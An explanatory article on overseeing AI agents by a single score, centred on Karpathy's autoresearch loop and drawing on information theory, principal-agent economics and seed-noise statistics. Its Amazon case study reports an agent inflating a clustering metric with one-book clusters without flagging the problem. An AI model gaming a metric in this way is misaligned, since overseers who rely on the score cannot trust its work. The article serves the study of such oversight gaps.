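# Overseeing AI agents through a single reported number

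## How one number comes to stand for an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a delegated task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person approving each step. Agents now work for hours or days and produce far more than the person who started them can read, so that person tends to judge the result by a number, such as a model's error on test data or a count of finished tasks. Overseeing an agent through a single reported number means deciding whether to accept its work based largely or entirely on that number.

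A *metric* is a rule that turns a piece of finished work into one number, called the *score*. The program or judge that computes the score is the *evaluator*. Most metrics are *proxies*, meaning they stand in for a goal they do not fully capture. An *oversight channel* is any route by which information about the agent's work reaches the person judging it. Examples include the score, the code the agent changed, and the *transcript*, which is the full record of what the agent did during a run, including its recorded reasoning.

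### The autoresearch loop

The best-known example is Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), a small public code repository that appeared in March 2026. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees and later led AI at Tesla. The repository lets a coding agent spend the night trying to improve the way a small language model trains on a single graphics processor (GPU). Only three files matter:

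- `train.py` contains the model and the code that trains it, about 630 lines in all. The agent may change anything in this file, from the model's architecture to the size of the batches of text it trains on.
- `prepare.py` contains the data preparation and the evaluator. The agent may not change it.
- `program.md` contains the human's instructions, in ordinary English. Karpathy's idea is that the researcher stops editing the Python code and edits this file instead.

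The agent works in a *keep-if-improved loop*. It changes `train.py` and trains the model for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, not counting start-up, and the evaluator computes the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version and tries something else.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of unfamiliar text using the model's predictions. It is the sum of −log₂ *p* over every token (word fragment) in the validation text, divided by the text's length in bytes, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, so a score of 0.72 means the model predicts well enough to compress the text to about 9% of its size. The sum is divided by bytes rather than tokens because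 the agent may change the model's vocabulary, which would shift a per-token score even if quality stayed the same. Giving every model the same five minutes likewise makes scores comparable across model sizes, although Karpathy notes that they are not comparable across machines.

The rule for keeping a change leaves some room for judgement. According to a guide by the software vendor Verdent, the instructions also say that a tiny gain is not worth ugly extra code, and that deleting code without losing performance is always a win. But the agent makes that judgement itself. The same instructions tell it never to stop once the loop has begun, and note that the human might be asleep.

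Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it found 20 helpful changes in about 700 experiments. Together they shortened the training of a larger model by 11%, as Kahn reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026). The underlying figures are in the *Leaderboard* of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small models cheaply. It records how long it takes to train a model on eight GPUs to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined score over 22 evaluations. The agent's changes cut that time from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy reported in the online discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026) that a second round reached 1.65 hours.

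The changes came from a private version of autoresearch that seems to have differed from the public one, since consecutive five-minute runs come to at most 576 in 48 hours, not 700. More importantly, the agent was lowering the prediction error of a 12-layer model, whereas the 11% is a saving in the hours a 24-layer model needs to reach a fixed standard. The smaller model's error served as a proxy for the larger model's training time, and in this case improving the first also improved the second. Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand, and *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, a trade-press account, reports that he was surprised the method still found so much.

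Some critics told Karpathy that this was little more than AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that large labs have run for years. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because here a language model writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. This difference matters for oversight whether or not the approach is new. In a conventional search, a person defines the options beforehand, so the winner is something a person thought of. An agent that writes arbitrary code can produce a change that no person has considered, and people may know nothing about it except that it improved the score.

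### Why the person ends up reading only the score

At twelve experiments an hour, the agent runs about 100 in a night. If the person spent five minutes on each in the morning, enough to read the changed lines and skim the agent's reasons, the review would take eight hours and twenty minutes. That is about as long as the agent took to do the work, and by then it would have run another hundred. Reviewing the 700 experiments of the two-day run this way would take more than 58 hours, but the person can scan a column of 100 scores in a minute or two.

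Reading only the changes that the agent kept is practical, but the score has already determined which changes those are. Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of one run with 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15. Reviewing those 15 at five minutes each would take an hour and a quarter, and Karpathy confined the edits to one file partly so that people could review them. But reviewers would miss any good idea that scored badly in its five-minute experiment, because it would be among the 68 discarded. According to the chart's caption, every kept change helped and the agent was correct to discard all the others, but the chart can show only whether the score improved each time.

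Later systems of this kind push the person further out. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses such a loop to search for statistical models that are easy to interpret, instructs its agent not to pause to ask the human whether to go on. If the agent stops anyway, an automatic message tells it to continue, typically for 50 to 200 rounds. The final experiments generated about 70 million tokens, which no one is going to read through. (This loop has two metrics, so the habit of not reading doesn't depend on there being exactly one.)

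People also use the results. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop that built a program for aligning text with recitations of the Quran, starting from a stub that did nothing. The winning version did roughly ten times better on held-out data than a pipeline that engineers had refined over months, and it has replaced that pipeline in the live application. The paper predicts that this kind of loop will spread because it is the cheapest way to get unattended engineering work out of coding agents.

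The method has already spread beyond training models. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant on Liquid, the company's open-source template engine, and proposed a set of small optimizations that made it 53% faster at parsing and rendering, as the programmer Willison noted. The AI company Anthropic has run teams of agents in parallel on an AI safety problem, how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one that supervises it. Their results are measured by "performance gap recovered", the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full potential that a method closes. Anthropic picked the problem partly because its results can be graded with a number, which it says is not true of most alignment research. Karpathy makes a broader claim in a post that Kahn quotes, writing that agents can work on "any metric you care about that is reasonably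 efficient to evaluate".

Outside research loops, the single number is commonly the share of tests passed or a headline figure on a dashboard. In coding work, automatic tests run the agent's program, and the person accepts the code when enough of them pass. A dashboard figure, such as the number of customer requests resolved this week, sums up the work of many agents at once.

### The case for a single number

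None of this is simply laziness. Machine learning teams were working towards single numbers long before agents arrived, and they had good reasons.

Andrew Ng gives the standard argument in *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a practical guide for teams. He compares two programs that pick out pictures of cats. Program A has a precision of 95% (95% of the pictures it labels as cats are cats) and a recall of 90% (it finds 90% of all the cats). Program B has 98% and 85%. Neither is plainly better, so the team gets stuck or argues. Ng suggests combining the two figures into one, for example the F1 score, which is 2 / (1/precision + 1/recall). A then gets 92.4% and B gets 91.0%, so the team picks A. This saves only a few minutes on a single choice, but Ng's main point is that a team trying dozens of ideas works faster when one number ranks them all and gives it a direction to work in. Google's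 guide for developers gives much the same advice, because different models can score best on different metrics.

If running time matters as well as accuracy, Ng would set a limit on running time, say 100 milliseconds, and pick the most accurate program within it, rather than combine the two in one formula. Ng would then choose a program with 92% accuracy that takes 95 milliseconds over one with 95% accuracy that takes 1,500. With several criteria, the team sets limits on all but one and maximizes the last. In Karpathy's loop, likewise, the five minutes is a limit and the agent improves bits per byte.

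In *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho credits much of the success of predictive modelling to what the linguist Mark Liberman called the Common Task Framework. The framework needs a public training dataset, competitors who all try to predict the same thing from it, and a scoring referee that runs each entry on test data the competitors cannot see and automatically reports its accuracy. Donoho calls this framework, together with a culture of prediction, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. A common score lets strangers compare their work without having to trust one another's descriptions of it.

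Another reason to use a single number with agents is that a program can act on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of Karpathy's loop to its "scalar and unambiguous" signal, since the validation loss either fell or did not. Without such a signal, the agent would have to stop after every experiment and wait for someone's opinion, so it could not run a hundred experiments a night.

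These arguments seem right, but they establish only that a single number is a good way to *rank* attempts, and Ng and Donoho both had in mind people who knew what they had submitted. Ng's team wrote each version of the cat detector themselves. Ng's book also has several chapters on going through individual mistakes by hand, so the team also looks at the pictures the program got wrong. Donoho's referee keeps the test data away from the competitors, while an agent in a keep-if-improved loop sees its score on the same validation text after each of hundreds of attempts.

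### One channel among several, or the only one

A person can therefore use the same figure in two quite different ways. They may use it to decide what to look at first, and then look, or it may be all they ever see. The test is whether, if the score were good and the work bad, the person would have another way to find out, and whether finding out would change their decision.

Karpathy used more than one measure to check the most famous result of single-number research, an agent's 20 changes to nanochat. Before accepting the changes, Karpathy trained the larger model five times with identical settings. The average CORE score was 0.2690, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565, so on that score alone there was room to shorten the training and post an even better time. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, Karpathy held back because validation loss left much less margin, at 0.71808 against 0.71854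 for the previous record. The project also rejects faster code if it is bloated or too esoteric, or if it works for only one size of model. *nanochat* (2025) lists memory use and training throughput, along with the two quality scores, among the things Karpathy watches when experimenting by hand.

Prime Intellect's research agents also compete on one number, the training steps a small model needs to reach a set validation loss. But the company publishes the transcripts, the agents' scratchpads and its monitors' reports along with the ranking, so an outsider who doubts a record can check how the agent achieved it.

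Someone who wakes up, reads the best score in the log and puts that version into use made one important judgement before the run began, the choice of metric. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which presents a more elaborate research agent called Arbor, observes that the evaluator and metric people provide shape the kinds of ideas the agent can discover. If the metric was slightly off, the loop will not correct it. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), a study in which agents modified a small model that reads images and text, found that the agents optimized whatever the protocol measured and that "nothing inside the loop questions whether that is the intended target".

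## Listing what the number leaves out

Whoever sets up a keep-if-improved loop has to check that the metric suits the goal, preferably before the first experiment. A simple method is to list everything the goal includes and ask, for each item, whether the score would change if that item went badly wrong. If it would not, the score leaves that item out, and someone must either check it another way or accept not knowing whether it has gone wrong.

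### Different work with the same score

Suppose a company asks an agent to write a program that reads suppliers' invoices and enters the amounts in the accounts. The agent reports that the program reads 97% of 1,000 sample invoices correctly. Many different programs would get that score. Even if they differed only in which 30 invoices they misread, there would be about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possibilities. The table lists the kinds of difference that usually matter.

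| What the score leaves out | One program that scores 97% | Another program that scores 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Finds the total on each invoice | Recognizes the sample files and looks up stored answers |
| Side effects | Changes nothing else | Alters a shared date setting that the payroll program relies on |
| Rare bad cases | Misreads 30 amounts by a cent each | Misreads 29 amounts by a cent each and enters $900 as $90,000 |
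| Number of attempts | The agent's first version | The best of 400 versions |
| Cost | $30 of computing | $3,000 of computing |
| Maintenance | 200 lines that an engineer can follow | 6,000 lines that nobody can follow |

Which rows matter depends on the job. If the company needs the program only once, it can ignore maintenance. Rare bad cases probably deserve the most suspicion. An average weights errors by how often they occur and not by what they cost, so this metric counts an $89,100 mistake the same as a one-cent mistake.

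A person who has only the score may try to get some of this back by plotting its trend, averaging it over a week or asking another AI model to interpret it. A theorem known as the *data-processing inequality* rules this out. Let X be whether the work serves the goal, Y the full record of the work, and Z a score that the evaluator computes from Y alone. The *mutual information* I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It equals H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is what remains of it, on average, for someone who knows Y. The inequality is

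I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y),

and it applies again to anything that someone computes from Z. Lecture notes from TTIC, a computer science institute in Chicago, give a short proof. Anyone who knows Y can work out Z, so H(X|Y) is the same as H(X|Y,Z). Taking Y away leaves H(X|Z), which is at least as large, because on average losing information cannot reduce uncertainty. Yao Xie sums up the theorem in slides for a course at Duke University: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

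People can still use knowledge from other sources. Someone who knows that the sample contains no handwritten invoices can rightly discount the 97%, but they learned that from the sample, not the score. The score loses no information about X if it is a *sufficient statistic* for X, meaning that the rest of the record adds nothing about X once a person knows the score. In that case, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

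### When the loss matters

Most of what a score leaves out is harmless, because missing information matters only if it would change a decision. For example, the 97% also leaves out the names of the program's variables, but nobody would reject the program because of them.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) made this idea precise. An experiment here is any observation whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world, so reading a score and reviewing the work in full are both experiments. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can attain with it any expected loss attainable with the other. *The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) states the same condition in terms of an experiment's value for a given decision, which is the expected payoff of someone who sees the result and then takes the best action.

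By Blackwell's theorem, one experiment is at least as valuable as another for every decision exactly when the second is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that a person could produce the second from the first by processing it and adding noise, without knowing anything more about the state. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states, such as good work and bad work, and in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. A score computed from the record of the work is a garbling of that record, so someone who could read the whole record without spending time or money would never do worse, on any decision, than someone who had only the score. Many pairs of experiments have no such ranking. Two metrics may each be better for some decisions, in which case asking which is more informative makes sense only for a specific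 decision.

But reading the record is not free, and "at least as valuable" allows for no difference at all. An invented example shows how to weigh the two. Suppose half of the work that passes is good. Accepting good work is worth 1, accepting bad work costs 3, and rejecting work is worth 0. A full review costs 0.2 and always tells good work from bad. The person then has three options, with these average payoffs per item:

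- Accept everything that passes: 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.
- Reject everything: 0.
- Review everything that passes and accept only the good work: 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Reviewing the work gives a payoff 1.3 higher than trusting the score, but only 0.3 higher than discarding all the work, which is what someone who can't review should do here. The 0.3 includes a reduction for doing the review. Without that reduction the gain over discarding would be 0.5, so reviewing is worthwhile whenever the reduction is less than 0.5.

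The answer depends on the share *p* of passing work that is good. Accepting everything on the score alone yields *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, and reviewing yields *p* − 0.2. Accepting everything beats rejecting once *p* exceeds 75%, and it beats reviewing once *p* exceeds about 93%. At 95%, accepting everything yields 0.8 and reviewing yields 0.75, so reviewing is no longer worthwhile, even though the score leaves out just as much as before.

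Information can also be worth nothing if it doesn't change a decision. Suppose a quick check sorts the passing work into two equal piles, one 70% good and the other 30% good. The check provides about 0.12 bits of information about quality, but neither pile reaches the 75% needed for acceptance, so the person rejects both, as they would have without the check. If the piles were 80% and 20% good, the person would accept the better one, and the check would be worth 0.1 per item.

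The calculation depends most on *p*. Every item in question has passed, so the score cannot be used to estimate *p*, and someone has to review some of the passing work instead. That estimate may soon be out of date, because an agent that works towards the score can change what kind of work passes.

### How a blind spot redirects effort

Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent (here a person) and cannot fully observe what the agent does. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, analysed a version in which the agent privately chooses an action *a*, such as how hard to work. The action is a burden to the agent, and *a* and luck together determine a result *x*. The principal pays the agent according to *x*. Holmstrom asked when both sides could gain if the pay also depended on another signal, *y*.

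His answer, now known as the *informativeness principle*, is that *y* is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that *x* does not already carry. The signal is worthless when the joint probability of *x* and *y* has the form

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) · *h*(*x*, *a*),

because the action then appears only in a factor that does not involve *y*. In that case *x* is a sufficient statistic for the action, the same condition under which a score loses nothing. Teaching slides from Duke University (2025) make the link to Blackwell explicit: *y* adds value unless *x* dominates it in Blackwell's sense.

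In insurance, the size of a loss can be a worthless signal. Suppose a homeowner can make a burglary less likely but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer can then learn about the homeowner's precautions only from whether a burglary happened, not from how much was taken. A risk-neutral insurer should therefore charge a fixed deductible and pay the rest of any loss.

People who oversee AI agents can apply the same test to a report. If the report already gives the share of 400 tests that passed, the number that failed adds nothing, but a list of the files the agent changed probably adds something. Noise alone is no reason to reject a signal. In Holmstrom's model, even casual supervision helps if what it finds depends at all on what the agent did. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists consider this the most robust result in the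 literature on hidden actions. But the result assumes that the signal costs nothing to collect and use, and Holmstrom points out that it doesn't show how valuable a signal is.

His 1979 model has only one kind of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. The main part of their analysis makes these assumptions:

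- The agent has one stock of attention and can spend it on any task, so more attention to one task makes attention to the others more costly.
- The agent will do some work without a bonus, because work is pleasant up to a point, and within that range will divide the time as the principal asks.
- Pay is a fixed sum plus an amount proportional to measured performance.
- The principal measures some tasks imperfectly and others not at all.

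Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the test, and say a fixed wage would be better. In the model, the critics are right if the unmeasured task is essential, so that the job is worth nothing without it. The best contract then pays a fixed wage and no bonus, because any bonus for the measured task draws all the attention away from the other one.

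For example, an agent might have ten hours to split between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Its score is *m*, the hours it spends on the measured task. The value of its work to the principal is √(*m* × *u*), where *u* is the hours it spends on the unmeasured task.

| Hours on measured task | Hours on unmeasured task | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
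| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On a fixed wage, the agent is willing to split the time evenly, and the value is 5. With even a tiny bonus per point, the agent spends all ten hours on the measured task, so the score doubles and the value falls to zero. The score is a good guide to the value for the first five hours spent on the measured task, and someone who compared the two only in that range would reasonably trust it. The damage also depends on how the tasks combine. If the value were *m* + *u*, every split would be worth 10, and leaving *u* out of the score would do no harm.

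In his 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmstrom concludes that an employer can encourage a hard-to-measure task either by rewarding a measure of it, even a poor one, or by weakening the rewards for competing tasks. He also describes a case where effort that is worthless to the employer raises the score just as well as useful effort does. His example is Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties.

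Two laws from the 1970s make a similar point without a model. Goodhart's law, from the economist Charles Goodhart, says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it as a means of control. Campbell's law, from the psychologist Donald Campbell, says that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and distort what it was supposed to monitor. The Atlanta public schools are an example of Campbell's law. Holmstrom reports that after a federal law tied consequences to test results, investigators found cheating on the 2009 tests at 44 of 56 schools.

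Neither law predicts when the breakdown will come or how bad it will be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which it occurs with an artificial agent. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the agent's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the agent's optimization settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

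Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100, and the objective covers only revenue and engagement. With 5 for each attribute, the total value is 20. If diversity and well-being fall to zero, the other two can rise to about 7.1 each, so the objective rises from 10 to 14.1 while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1. In the run they plot, which starts from high diversity and well-being, the total value rises at first, then levels off and drops quickly. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the loss can be arbitrarily large if the attributes left out of the objective can fall far enough. That result assumes the agent optimizes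 without end, so it is a poor guide to how much damage one night of experiments will do, though the direction of the drift seems more likely to carry over than its size.

Mentioning every part of the goal may not be enough either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case in which the proxy gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one for an intermediate state. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in a state that earns little. Staying in the intermediate state therefore earns more on average, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

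A theory of employees applies only partly to AI agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that designing an AI system is much like designing a contract, since both designers have to translate what they want into something they can implement. But an AI agent earns no wage, bears no financial risk and has no personal time to give up, so Holmstrom's trade-off between incentives and risk has no obvious counterpart. Its time isn't fixed at ten hours either, because the person can usually buy more computing. Trade-offs remain where there is a hard limit, such as the five minutes per experiment in Karpathy's loop.

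A loop that keeps only the changes that improve a score can neglect unmeasured work even if the agent has no wish to neglect it. Suppose the score is speed, and the agent proposing changes has no preference between clear code and fast code. The loop keeps changes that make the code faster, including those that make it harder to read, and discards changes that only make it clearer. After a few hundred rounds, the code is fast and probably hard to follow. Paying a human employee a fixed wage helps because it removes the reason to neglect part of the job. In the loop, the rule for keeping changes causes the neglect, so telling the agent to care about clarity will help only to the extent that the rule keeps the clearer changes it proposes.

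### The Amazon book-recommendation study

*AutoResearch at Production Scale*, a paper from Amazon (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of a blind spot in this kind of loop. The team ran Karpathy's method for twelve weeks on two systems behind the company's book recommendations, with more than 220 experiments in all.

One of the systems, which they call System B, sorts millions of books into a hierarchy. It gives each book a sequence of codes. Books with the same first code belong to the same broad cluster, books that also share the second code belong to a narrower cluster within it, and so on. The agent adjusted the settings and architecture of the model that assigns the codes, and its main score was *weighted coherence*:

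0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

L1, L2 and L3 measure how alike the books within a cluster are at the first, second and third levels. Each averages the cosine similarity between the books' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are closer together for similar books. The first level gets the most weight because customers most often encounter books that share only the first code. Random assignment scored 0.26, and a version that engineers tuned by hand over two or three days scored 0.348.

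The agent found that it could raise this score by enlarging the codebook, the set of codes the model can assign. More codes make smaller clusters, and the books in a smaller cluster tend to be more alike. But at the deeper levels the clusters shrank to single books. These clusters were perfectly coherent but didn't help anyone browse, so the hierarchy was unusable.

The team responded by restricting the number of levels and adding a measure of whether the clusters were usable. They also reported several metrics to the agent instead of one, explained in its instructions why each mattered, and had a person check the results between runs. The agent still had a single target to optimize. The team wanted three criteria to hold at once: weighted coherence, genre purity (how far each cluster keeps to one genre) and median cluster size. None of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments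 in total, met all three.

Chandran and colleagues conclude that the conflict between the criteria is structural and that tuning would not remove it. Fifteen failures by one kind of search do not prove that, but the conclusion was useful because it led the researcher to stop tuning and design a processing step outside the model.

The best run reached a weighted coherence of 0.735, 2.1 times the hand-tuned figure. Most of the gain came in the first phase, when the agent raised the score from 0.348 to 0.691, partly by enlarging the codebook, a change that inflates the score. Some of the improvement is surely real, since the agent also found better architectures and the best run came after the team had added its guardrails. But a reader cannot tell from the ratio alone how much of the gain came from better clusters and how much from smaller ones. Chandran and colleagues say that they have not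 yet validated either system's metric against customer behavior, and that live trials are under way.

They call this failure "metric fixation" and describe an agent that optimized the metric faithfully but never checked whether it was the right metric, whether the targets were feasible, or whether the evaluation had flaws. They consider getting agents to make these checks the most fundamental open problem in their study, and advise other teams not to expect agents to make them.

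This description of what happened is fair, but it blames the agent more than the evidence supports. As the paper acknowledges, the agent's silence was partly by design, because it could change the training settings but not the evaluation. People chose the formula, which rewarded small clusters from the start. The agent raised its score through an ordinary setting that it had permission to change, although the paper considers an evaluator immune to gaming if the agent cannot edit it.

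The other system, System A, learns embeddings for retrieving books that a customer may want to buy next. Its score was Recall@6, which measures how often a customer's next purchase is among the six books nearest to an earlier one. The embeddings covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because they relied on records of books that customers had bought together. During an experiment on something else, the agent noticed the gap and built a fallback that used the books' text, which extended coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not raise the score, so the agent could look beyond its metric at least once. Chandran and colleagues attribute this to the statistics about the data that its instructions included, and say that without them it would have gone on optimizing the 17% indefinitely.

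They also say that System A could not suffer from metric fixation because it had only one metric and so no competing criteria. That seems backwards, since Recall@6 had a blind spot covering about 83% of the catalogue, and the team was less likely to notice it without a second figure that could conflict with the first.

A conscientious engineer would probably have mentioned the one-book clusters, and it is reasonable to want the same from an agent. But whoever set the metric could have caught the problem first, without running anything. When listing what a score leaves out, it helps to also ask how someone could most easily raise the score without doing the job. The easiest way to raise weighted coherence is to make the clusters smaller.

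## Checking whether a higher score is a real gain

Even when the metric suits the goal, part of any single score is luck. Two training runs of the same code end with slightly different scores, and any set of test questions suits some programs better than others. A keep-if-improved loop accumulates this luck because it keeps whatever scored best. Someone who finds a new best score in the log can start with the easier check, which is to run that version again and see whether the gain repeats. If it does, they can then score the version on data that played no part in the search.

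### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose an agent makes *N* changes to a program and none of them has any effect. Every version then has the same true score μ, but each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation *s*. The highest of the *N* scores is below μ + *zs* only if all *N* are, which has probability Φ(*z*)^*N*, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below *z*.

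For 100 attempts, take *z* = 2.46. A single score falls below μ + 2.46*s* with probability 0.993, and 0.993 multiplied by itself 100 times is about one half. So the best of 100 useless changes has an even chance of beating the true value by more than 2.46*s*. The average is slightly higher than this midpoint, because the best score is occasionally very high. It is μ + *e*·*s*, where

*e* = ∫ *z* · *N* · φ(*z*) · Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*

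and φ is the normal density. For 100 attempts, *e* is 2.51.

| Equally good attempts | Expected excess of the best score over the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 100 | 2.51*s* |
| 1,000 | 3.24*s* |

This upward bias in the best of many noisy scores is called the *selection effect*. It grows slowly after the first few attempts, so a short run is not much safer than a long one. Ten attempts produce about 60% as much bias as a hundred.

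In a real run, some changes do help. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a standard formula to this case. If the true quality of the attempts varies with standard deviation *t*, the winner leads the average attempt by *e*√(*t*² + *s*²), and a share *s*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of that lead is luck. When *t* equals *s*, the best of 100 attempts leads by about 3.5*s*, and half of that lead will disappear when someone measures the winner again. The new measurement is free of this bias if it is used alone, but averaging it with the original score would keep half of the bias.

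*Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) provides a measured value for *s*. The paper tests whether an ancient Chinese sequence can help train a small language model, using the same metric and five-minute limit as Karpathy's loop. One experiment ran identical code 30 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. The scores ranged from 1.732 to 1.773 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Lower is better, so the best run beat the average of 1.756 by 0.024 through chance alone. At this noise level, a night of 100 useless changes should produce a best score about 0.023 better than the true score. Two variants in the paper had earlier seemed to improve on the baseline by 0.023 and 0.021.

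The chart on the front page of Karpathy's repository includes a small example. It shows the run of 83 experiments in which the agent kept 15 changes, the last of which is labelled "random seed 42 -> 137". A new seed can't make a training method better. The model trained with seed 137 may have been slightly better than the one before it, but the loop was supposed to find a recipe that works elsewhere, and a seed that was lucky in one set-up is no more likely than any other to be lucky in the next.

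A later overnight session began by applying several of the earlier findings and then looked for new ones. A commenter in the repository's discussion pages quotes Karpathy as saying that seed 137 did not help this time, that a 5% warmup (raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training) did not reproduce either, and that "these things are fragile". The warmup failure seems more worrying, because anyone reading the code would dismiss a change of seed at once, but a warmup looks like a plausible improvement.

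The later session still lowered the error from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. When a user asked whether a drop of that size was noticeable, Karpathy replied that "these are real and substantial gains", according to VentureBeat. The drop of 0.028 is about three times the noise in the 30-seed experiment. But that experiment trained a four-layer model on an RTX 2060, a consumer graphics card, and the noise in Karpathy's set-up may have been larger or smaller. Whoever runs a loop should therefore measure the noise in their own set-up.

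### Measuring the noise floor and setting a threshold

The *noise floor* is how much the score varies when the same work is measured again. The simplest way to estimate it is to run the unchanged code several times with different seeds before the loop starts and calculate the standard deviation of the scores. With *n* runs, the estimate is typically off by about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)), which is 24% for ten runs and 13% for thirty. In Karpathy's loop, ten runs would take 50 minutes.

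*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares rerunning a training recipe with a different seed to measuring the same object twice to find out how precise a ruler is. The project had been comparing recipes as if a second run of the same recipe would return the same score. When its researchers varied only the seed, the spread in scores was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. One method examined in *Phantom Gains* (2026) trains a model on the answers it gives most often. With three different seeds, accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points, so someone who ran only the first would have reported an improvement.

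Coding agents' scores also vary between runs, even with settings meant to prevent this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarizes a study of 60,000 agent runs by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in which single-run results varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation stayed above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses its most likely next token.

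The noise floor, *s*, can set a threshold for keeping a change. The variances of two single runs add, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Two identical versions will differ by more than 1.96 × *s*√2, or about 2.8*s*, only 5% of the time. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how well AI models count things, applies this rule. Its noise floor is 0.70 percentage points, so it treats any gap smaller than 1.93 points between two single runs as no difference.

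That threshold suits one comparison, but a loop makes hundreds. Suppose repeated runs have established the baseline's true score, and the loop keeps any change that beats it by 2*s*. A useless change passes 2.3% of the time, so among 100 useless changes the chance that at least one passes is 90%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires a threshold of about 3.3*s*. At the noise level of the 30-seed experiment, this is 0.030 bits per byte, more than Karpathy's agent gained in its entire later session. Few single changes help that much, so a threshold this strict would discard most real improvements along with the false ones.

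A loop can save effort by repeating only the runs that look promising. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, built a team of research agents that does this on Karpathy's task, among others. A change that improves the score by more than 2*s* becomes the new best version immediately. If the improvement is smaller, an agent runs the change again with a second seed, and the system accepts it only if both runs beat the current best. The reruns also provide the estimate of *s*, as the square root of

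(1/2*n*) × the sum of (first score − second score)² over *n* pairs.

For example, if three pairs differed by 0.010, 0.014 and 0.006, *s* would be about 0.0074. The system starts using the estimate after three pairs and stops updating it after five, so the estimate needs little data but is rough.

Gao and colleagues want to prevent what they call "champion pollution". All their agents build on the current best version, so after one false promotion, every later comparison uses a bad baseline. Their rule only partly prevents this. If the current best version's recorded score is exactly right, 26% of useless changes still get through, compared with 50% in a loop with no threshold. A useless change has a 2.3% chance of beating the recorded score by more than 2*s* and a 47.7% chance of landing in the range that calls for a rerun, which half of those changes pass. A second rerun would lower the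 total to 14%.

A worthwhile gain can also be too small to detect in a single run. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain *d* at the usual 5% error level requires about 16(*s*/*d*)² runs of each version, where *s* is the run-to-run standard deviation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that switching three coding agents to a stronger model raised their average score by 0.0091, or 0.87 standard deviations, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1. The paper estimates that detecting this gain takes about 21 runs, which agrees with the formula, and that telling two of the agents apart on the same model takes between 39 and 113 runs.

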